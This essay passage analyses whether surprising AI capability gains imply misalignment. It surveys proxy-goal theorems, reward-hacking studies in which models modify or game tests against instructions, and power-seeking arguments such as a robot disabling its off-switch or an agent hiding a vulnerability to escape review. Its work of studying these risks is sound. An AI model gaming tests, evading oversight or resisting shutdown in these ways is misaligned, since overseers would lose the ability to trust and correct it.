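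### An accident with an accepted goal

Accidents do not require malice. Nielsen mentions researchers who did not know how strong their engineered mousepox would be and accidentally made a strain that killed mice vaccinated against the disease.

An AI system could cause a similar accident. Suppose a hospital's security team asks a model to find flaws in its network and demonstrate each one. When the team tried this with earlier models, the demonstrations never worked, so it runs the new model on the live network. The model finds a flaw like the one in OpenBSD, which let anyone crash a machine remotely by sending it specially crafted data. It demonstrates the flaw, and the machines that monitor patients crash.

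The model gave the demonstration the team had asked for, but the team had underestimated its abilities. Had the team known how capable the model was, it would have used a copy of the network. The model's dispositions were partly to blame, since a more careful model would have asked for permission first. But earlier models also demonstrated flaws without asking, and the team was happy with that. The habit became dangerous only because the new model was good enough for its demonstrations to work. Better testing of the model's abilities would have prevented the accident without any change to its goals.

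### What counts as an accident

Some researchers use the word "accident" more broadly than this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of AI systems. One example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so covers the mess up. The robot is misaligned because it is competently pursuing the wrong objective, but its behaviour also counts as an accident. Under this definition, it is confusing to say that unexpected abilities support arguments from accident but not from misalignment. The claim has to be that they support arguments from accidents caused by ignorance or breakdown, but not from accidents caused by a wrong objective.

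Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, whereas in a mistake it does not know that its actions will lead to harm. The hospital case is a mistake. But this distinction depends on what the system knows, while Carlsmith's depends on what is wrong with its objectives, so the two can classify the same system differently. A simple game-playing agent with a badly chosen reward is misaligned by Carlsmith's definition but probably not by DeepMind's, because it probably doesn't "know" anything about its developers' intentions.

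Structural risks come from the way people, organisations and AI systems interact, so changing the behaviour of any one of them would not be enough to prevent the harm. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that dividing risks into accidents and misuse overlooks these. One of their concerns is nuclear deterrence, which partly depends on each country being unable to find all of its rival's weapons. If AI made the weapons easy to find, leaders might feel pressure to strike first, even though no system had malfunctioned and nobody had used one for a purpose its makers had forbidden. An unexpected ability could easily create this kind of danger. Such abilities therefore support more than arguments about misuse and accident, unless "misuse" covers nearly everything people do with AI that turns out badly.

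The AI researcher David Krueger objected to the same division in 2023, partly because the word "accident" makes a catastrophe sound like an innocent mistake. Competing developers may knowingly take a serious risk. The objection also applies to unexpected abilities, because a company that has been surprised by several models in a row can hardly treat the next surprise as bad luck.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them in two ways. The first classification sorts each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. In 21% of the coded risks, the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI. This classification doesn't distinguish unexpected strength from an unexpected goal. The hospital's model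 and a misaligned model that causes harm as a side effect would both count as an AI causing unintentional harm after deployment. The second classification sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm, and it does make the distinction, with one category for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones and another for AI with dangerous capabilities.

| Scheme | Where misaligned behaviour belongs | What a capability surprise alone supports |
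|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accident | Misuse, and accidents that do not come from a wrong objective |
| Google DeepMind | Its own category, if the system knows it is causing unintended harm | Misuse, mistakes and structural risks |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Mostly accident, possibly with structural causes | Misuse, some accidents and structural risks |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Harm caused by an AI, whether intentional or not | Harm caused by people or by an AI |
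| Slattery and colleagues, by kind of harm | Its own category, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | Misuse and dangerous capabilities |

The labels change from row to row, but in every scheme an argument about wrong goals needs evidence about goals.

### Power as the main danger

Nielsen thinks people pay too much attention to whether an AI system will escape human control. His essay is about artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at virtually every cognitive task. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology capable of destroying humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Superintelligence would speed up science, so it might uncover a recipe that people would otherwise find centuries later or never. It would also reduce the expertise needed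 to follow one.

Nielsen doubts that anyone could have the benefits of such a system without this danger. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics, but also to nuclear weapons. He sees the fundamental problem as the power that the machines confer, whether people or the machines themselves wield it. He complains that the focus on rogue machines leads people who find them implausible to dismiss existential risk entirely. But he does not predict that AI will stay under control, and he denies that he is worried only about misuse.

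This position is compatible with the claim that unexpected abilities alone do not support an argument from misalignment, but it makes that claim less comforting. Even if a system's dispositions are fine, its power could still do harm in other ways, such as through misuse or accidents.

Nielsen's argument doesn't depend on surprise either, since a recipe for ruin would be just as deadly if everyone had predicted it. Surprise matters when he considers the best reply, that institutions will deal with dangers as they arise, as they have in the past. Institutions can do this only if they have enough time. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

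The argument has two obvious weaknesses. First, as Nielsen admits, nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, so the argument's strength depends on how likely one is to exist. Second, a reader who replied to the essay pointed out that AI systems could take over without any special technology if people had already put them in charge of enough robots and infrastructure. In that case, whether the systems would turn against people is the central question after all.

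### How alignment can increase misuse

If power is the main danger, making AI systems more obedient may not help. Nielsen argues that alignment work makes advanced AI easier to sell, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a more direct argument about AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. Nobody could use such a system to set up a dictatorship if it ignored their instructions, so catastrophic misuse requires a system that is at least fairly well aligned with its operators. Successful alignment would reduce the risk that the system takes over, but it would give its operators more power than anyone can be trusted with.

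Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this trade-off is inevitable. They argue that some approaches to alignment could in principle leave the risk of misuse unchanged, but that many current techniques plausibly increase it. The risk depends largely on whose wishes the system follows. A model that follows its developer's wishes can refuse to help a terrorist, so better alignment may well reduce misuse by ordinary users. Such alignment does not protect against misuse by the developer, or by a government that takes control of the developer.

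Refusals also tend to fail once a model is public. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus. Developers can protect their models better if they keep them on their own computers. Anthropic judges that the cybersecurity safeguards on two of its later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, are extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

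Greater ability can cancel out the safety gained from better alignment. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, although the model sometimes did things in testing that nobody had requested. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, mainly because it was more capable. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places. This comparison assumes that the guide still makes occasional mistakes. Likewise, greater ability adds to the risk from misalignment only if some chance of misalignment remains.

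## Unforeseen means to a foreseen goal

Developers can know exactly what goal a system has without knowing how it will pursue it. This is the basis of a serious objection to the claim that unexpected abilities alone do not support an argument from misalignment. A system might keep the goal its developers gave it, become more capable, and find a terrible way to achieve it.

Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI with the goal of making people smile. Telling jokes would work, but a capable enough AI could more efficiently paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. Its programmers could forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles. According to an essay published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Bostrom expects this fix to fail because the AI might alter people's brain chemistry instead.

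*Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to the book, gives the standard reply to the objection that an AI this clever would know what its programmers meant: it would know, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, came to a similar view. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes her worry in the mid-2010s that a cleaning robot would clear away a house of cards because it did not know that people cared about the cards. By 2024, Google's model Gemini could tell that people probably did care. Dragan worried instead that developers had no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the system's objective.

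In one of Dragan's examples, developers reward a coding model whenever a change it writes goes into use. While people review every change, writing decent code is a good way to earn the reward. Later the developers trust the model more and stop reviewing everything, which gives it new options. The reward is the same, but the best way to earn it is now to slip in a vulnerability that lets the model deploy changes without oversight.

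The usual comparison is with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the wish as an incomplete representation of what Midas wanted. Midas knew the wording of his wish but had not worked out that it would apply to his food.

### A model with three options

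Let $A$ be the set of options a system can find and carry out. Let $U$ be the score it tries to maximise and $V$ the value of each option to the system's developers. The system picks the option in $A$ with the highest $U$. When it becomes more capable, $A$ grows to $A'$, which still contains all the old options.

If $U$ and $V$ are equal everywhere on $A'$, the extra ability cannot make the developers worse off. Call the old choice $a$ and the new one $a'$. Then

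$$V(a') = U(a') \ge U(a) = V(a)$$

The inequality holds because the system could still have chosen $a$. The first equality requires $U$ and $V$ to agree about the new option. It can fail if they agree only on the old set.

| Option | $U$ | $V$ | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | From the start |
| Second | 7 | 7 | From the start |
| Third | 100 | -50 | Only to the more capable system |

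The weaker system picks the second option, and its developers get 7. Any test they run at this stage will show that $U$ and $V$ agree perfectly. Once the system can reach the third option, it picks that one and the developers get -50, even though nobody has changed $U$. The developers foresaw the formula but not how it would rank options they had never seen.

The result depends on the numbers for the third option. If its $V$ had also been 100, the same gain in ability would have led to a very good outcome.

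The model also depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that the system's beliefs are accurate. A system that shared its developers' values completely could still choose a disaster by mistake, but that would be an accident. The second is that the system optimises fully. A system that stopped at the first option scoring at least 6 might never look at the third option. The last is that $V$ captures everything of value, including each option's side effects and other people's rights. Otherwise a choice could be excellent by $V$ and still be terrible. Developers who could write down such a $V$ would presumably use it as $U$.

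### Which surprise caused the harm

It is natural to blame the ability, because $U$ was the same before and after, and the system would behave well again if someone took the third option away. It is equally natural to say that the system was badly disposed from the start, because $U$ ranked the third option first even before the system could take it.

Both descriptions are true. The new ability accounts for the timing of the harm, and the ranking explains why the ability led to harm rather than benefit.

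Whether the system's dispositions surprised the developers depends on what they believed. Suppose they knew that the system would take the third option if it could, but were confident that it couldn't. Then only its ability surprised them, although they had not accepted its dispositions and were relying on its weakness to keep them safe. More likely, they saw the scores match on the first two options and assumed that this would continue, so they were wrong about what the system would tend to do.

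Either way, the case for misalignment depends on how $U$ ranks the new options. So discovering that $A$ has grown still does not logically imply that the system will do anything its developers reject.

However, the claim applies only where developers accept the system's dispositions, and these developers accepted $U$ after seeing only what it favoured in $A$. They can hardly have accepted what it favours among options they didn't know existed. This may not matter much for a translation program, which has few ways to do anything but translate. But when an agent searches widely for ways to raise a score, almost any big surprise about its capabilities will also leave its developers ignorant about its dispositions. How worried they should be depends on how often $U$ and $V$ differ on new options.

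### When an incomplete goal must go wrong

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy, or stand-in objective, always eventually diverges from what people want. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The designer gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that proxy.

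One of the paper's examples is a system that ranks content on a website. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The starting values below are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
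|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers gain, because revenue and engagement are low and can be improved with little sacrifice. Past the midpoint, the system keeps sacrificing diversity and well-being for smaller and smaller gains. Someone who watched only the first half would conclude that the proxy was good.

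The theorem covers much worse losses. For any level of utility $u$, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility to $u$ or below, whichever attributes the proxy mentions, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds if and only if, for every $u$, the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this condition means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the proxy among all possible states worth at least $u$. From there, the robot can always raise the proxy by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and giving it to a mentioned one, so it ends up in a state worth less than $u$.

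This strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions, namely that the robot never stops, the designer never corrects the proxy, and every omitted attribute competes for resources with the ones in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get different results when they relax these assumptions. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes as they are, gains measured by a suitable proxy are real gains. If the robot doesn't waste resources and the designer can update the proxy often enough, the designer can keep improving the world for as long as some attributes matter more than others at the margin. But this requires that the robot not interfere with the updates, and an agent pursuing its current proxy may have an instrumental reason to interfere.

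In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would have to give an agent to make a fixed goal safe. They consider goals defined only by outcomes, not by the actions that lead to them. Suppose an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent could not do this. Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained robot, which falls over and stays down, with a superintelligent one that rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

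Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designers' values that the agent's goal must contain:

$$\text{bits needed} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\varepsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The safety threshold is $v$, and $\varepsilon$ is close to the value people would get if the agent pursued an arbitrary goal. The factor $1/p$ appears because designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so they have to identify many acceptable ones.

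Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. These figures do not come from the theorem. If $p$ is one in a million, $v$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the data companies use to train AI models. The goal becomes impossible to specify only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or hard to attain. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, although an extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes.

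The paper's abstract applies its results to any objective that today's AI industry produces, but the conclusion is more careful. Developers usually stop training early and release a system that no longer learns. Such a system does not explicitly optimise the objective, and whether it behaves as if it did is an open question.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some intermediate level of optimisation can do better than an untrained agent even with a very crude goal. Developers who rely on limiting optimisation in this way have a direct reason to fear a capability surprise, because the limit protects them from the flaws in their goal.

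### Agents that became more able

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early test of whether this happens in practice, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built flawed rewards for reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated settings. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them on the true reward, which was meant to represent what the designers wanted. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

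| Setting | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents merged their car onto a motorway, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered the stopped one, but it also raised the average journey time. Every agent was physically able to stop the car, but only the larger ones found that strategy, which is why $A$ has to be the set of options a system can *find*.

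The drop was often sudden, so watching the smaller agents would have given little warning. In most cases the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated, yet the agents still found situations where the two diverged. But greater ability did not always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's own score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

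These results support the objection, but only for small agents in settings where the researchers had deliberately included the flaws. Pan and colleagues also trained a separate agent of each size on the same reward, which is not quite the same as watching one system keep its goal while it becomes more capable.

### Whether abler language models cheat more

Language models now exploit flawed tests often enough for researchers to measure the trend. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the automatic tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. On a set of realistic software tasks, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 76% of tasks when one expected answer was wrong and 54% when the tests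 contradicted each other. Newer Claude models were an exception, cheating less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The coding company Cursor found a steeper trend among later Claude models. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, compared scores on a benchmark of old software bugs with and without access to the internet and the project's history, where models could look up the published fix. Without access, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point, while Opus 4.8's, at its highest setting, fell by 14.1. GPT models showed no such increase. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop, 20.7 points, although it scored lower than Opus 4.8. A sensible programmer might also look up a known fix, so this is weaker evidence of a bad disposition than altering a test against instructions.

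Training models to reason through reinforcement learning seems to increase cheating. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after this training. The later model in every pair exploited flaws more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

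Other studies suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents visible tests and then scores them on hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, although the gap never disappeared. A weak model can have a large gap simply because it writes brittle code, so the trend may partly reflect competence. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports no significant trend over time overall, but a downward one among Anthropic's reasoning models.

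Even experiments that compare models of different sizes have produced conflicting results. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training with a cheating rate of 8%, while models with 7 or 8 billion reached 45% to 50%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited flawed rewards less, but the lowest rate was still 11.9%. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reviews much of this evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The review concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they cheat more often.

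The three-option model suggests why the results are mixed. A more capable system finds more ways to cheat, but it also gets better at doing the task honestly, so cheating may gain it less. More capable models usually cheat more on *ImpossibleBench*, which removes the honest way to pass, but seem to cheat less on *SpecBench*, which leaves an honest way open. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8 could also have solved Cursor's bugs honestly. Developers also train newer models not to cheat, which changes $U$ itself, so none of these comparisons between commercial models isolates the effect of ability on a system whose goal stays the same.

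*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer by changing only how hard it is to cheat. The researchers hid the answer to a word game in the computer's files. Two of the five models cheated every time when the answer was easy to find and never when it was harder to find. They may have failed to find it, in which case their good behaviour in the harder versions is weak evidence of what they would do if they were more capable.

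Cheating can also hide how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time the task takes a person. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider either figure a robust measure of what the model could do.

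Small changes to a task can sharply reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 stop and ask for human help, its cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The same change reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. So a developer who discovers that a new model can do more than expected can't assume that a safeguard that worked on another model will work on this one.

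## Whether nearly any goal leads to power-seeking once ability is high enough

The three-option model does not specify how often a more capable system's new options would be bad for people. If nearly every goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, those options would often be bad, whatever its developers asked for. Developers could know the system's goal, find it harmless, underestimate only its ability, and still end up with a system that seeks power over them.

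In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls an early version of this idea from a conversation around 1990, when Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarked that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

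### The coffee-fetching robot

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off before it delivers, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Let $q$ be the chance that the robot delivers the coffee if nobody interferes, and $p$ the chance that the person would switch it off first. If coffee is worth 1 and nothing else is worth anything, the robot's two plans have these expected values:

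$$\text{leave the person alone: } (1-p)\,q \qquad \text{press the button: } q$$

Pressing is better by $pq$, however small $p$ is. With $p$ at 0.01 and $q$ at 0.9, pressing is worth 0.9 and not pressing is worth 0.891, so the robot presses. It does so because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, not because it has a survival instinct or dislikes people.

Suppose an earlier version of the robot did not understand what the button did, and its developers only saw it deliver coffee. After an upgrade, it works out what the button is for and disables the person. Its goal is the same as before, and only its ability was unexpected. This looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that unexpected abilities alone do not support a misalignment argument.

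In this example, however, pressing the button has no downside for the robot. If pressing it carries a penalty $c$, which could include an aversion to hurting people, the robot presses only when $pq$ is greater than $c$. Here $pq$ is 0.009, so even a very mild aversion would stop it, though a stronger one would be necessary if the person were almost certain to switch it off. Russell's conclusion follows mathematically for a robot that cares only about coffee, but that is already a strong assumption about its dispositions.

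### A public argument about domination

Russell defended the example in an online exchange in September 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just argued in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell replied that his robot would disable the person even though it had no such drive.

LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but pointed out that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that anyone clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would know not to give it an open-ended objective without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. If it still behaved badly, he said, people could add new terms to its objective. LeCun believed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do, and gave orangutans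 as an example of animals that do not try to dominate others.

Zador added that attacking people would be risky for the robot because they might retaliate. A robot too powerful to worry about retaliation could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

Russell argued that companies already gave powerful systems the wrong objectives, citing Facebook, which had once maximised clicks. LeCun drew the opposite lesson, because Facebook had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, concluded that the disagreement came down to whether people could handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell was not.

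By this point they were mostly arguing about which objectives people would give machines and whether people could correct them in time. These are questions about dispositions, and nobody can answer them by measuring a machine's intelligence. LeCun's reassurance that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous is also out of date, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 worked out their own strategy over several days.

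### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together. Applied to power, they are:

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Having power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. |
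| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own. |

In his definition, Bostrom moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit as if the first implied the second. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The philosopher Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he values it less than the time it would take to earn. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is an even stronger claim. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

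These examples depend on people having many goals that restrain one another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence arguments usually assume a single overriding goal. Humans don't have one, and language models learn from texts that express many different human goals and values.

Thorstad also thinks that ordinary misalignment is too weak to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about disempowering humanity, or value something else so much that it outweighed this concern. He accepts that faulty rewards and poor generalisation can produce wrong goals, but doubts that such errors would become catastrophic in systems that understand what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone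 tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This answer is weak evidence of what a model would do, as opposed to what it understands. GPT-5 presumably understood the instruction not to modify the tests in *ImpossibleBench*, but still cheated on most tasks in one version. However, cheating on a programming test falls far short of disempowering humanity, so Thorstad is right that the argument needs more.

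### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to fill this gap with mathematics. It represents the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, which means it always acts to collect the most reward over time, with later rewards weighted by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

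Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction keeps the total finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over possible reward functions. So a state gives an agent more power if the agent could collect more reward from there, on average across the many goals it might have.

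Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The main result compares actions that lead to different parts of the world. If one part offers a relabelled copy of every option in the other, and usually some more, then going to the larger part is optimal for at least as many reward functions. In a simplified case, a very patient agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. If we assign any four different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the orders, and the agent avoids it in the rest. With a hundred states, it would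 avoid shutdown in 99% of the orders.

The proof does not cover how developers would choose among these orders. It applies to agents that act optimally, not to systems produced by real training, which Turner and colleagues left to later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many agents that do not act optimally, provided that changing a parameter, such as how much they value each outcome, can redirect their choices. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems, but only "insofar as" they optimise the reward from their training. The work of Marklund and colleagues suggests that it is an open question how far the systems companies release optimise that reward.

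Thorstad objects that the theory does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit even if its assumptions hold. An agent that seeks power in this sense tries to be in a good position to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. Turner and colleagues also suggest that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture.

In another objection, Thorstad supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would do this, designers could easily prevent power-seeking by building a Dreamland. If they would instead recognise that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, then counting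 states is a poor way to predict their behaviour.

Thorstad's most convincing objection is about the rearranged rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at -100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would produce many more rearrangements that favour crime. But none of this makes him more likely to commit a crime, because he did not draw his values at random. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), argues that theorems which assume almost nothing about designers can show at most that designers need to use some judgement. Designers may still find that hard, but proving so requires evidence about training.

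### What random desires would favour

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and finds that much of Bostrom's list still fails. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks which acts she would be more likely to choose than if she picked at random. This is a low bar, since with ten options an act passes if she has more than a 10% chance of choosing it.

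Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her desires, and choosing acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. For example, if Sia's only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her. The bias towards having more choices may sometimes lead her to seek power, but Gallow doesn't equate this bias with power-seeking. One reader objected that more control over the future would be valuable for the vast majority of random desires, so most such agents would seek it early. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident of this.

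Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that allows everything another allows and something more. If the position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Staying alive usually increases power, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

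Real choices usually open up some possibilities and close off others, so it may not be clear which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses an example, shown here with four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

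| What the agent likes | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| One of the four outcomes | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Predicting what kind of power an agent will seek requires knowing something about its goals. An agent satisfied with every outcome but one wants the power to prevent that outcome, while one that only a single outcome would satisfy wants the power to bring it about.

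Gallow's results and the theorems provide little information about systems whose goals are far from random. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have, which training and human intentions will constrain. Convergence could therefore hold for most possible goals but not for the ones developers choose, or the reverse.

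### When greater ability tips the balance

The argument for convergence is strongest when ability is extreme. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in the best possible position to satisfy its desires, whatever they were. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He concludes that most agents of the kind he considers would find such power tempting, unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it had very large drawbacks.

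A simple model shows what a jump in ability could do. Put the value of gaining power at 1 for the agent, and the value of trying and failing at 0. Let $s$ be its chance of success, $u$ the value it expects if it does not try, and $h$ its aversion to what it would have to do to people. It tries if

$$s > u + h$$

Suppose that $u$ is 0.9 and $h$ is 0. A system with a 10% chance of successfully taking power behaves well because it does better by cooperating. If its ability improves until that chance is 95%, it tries to take power, even though its goals haven't changed and its developers may have watched it cooperate for years. But if $h$ is 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.1, so no chance of success is high enough for it to try.

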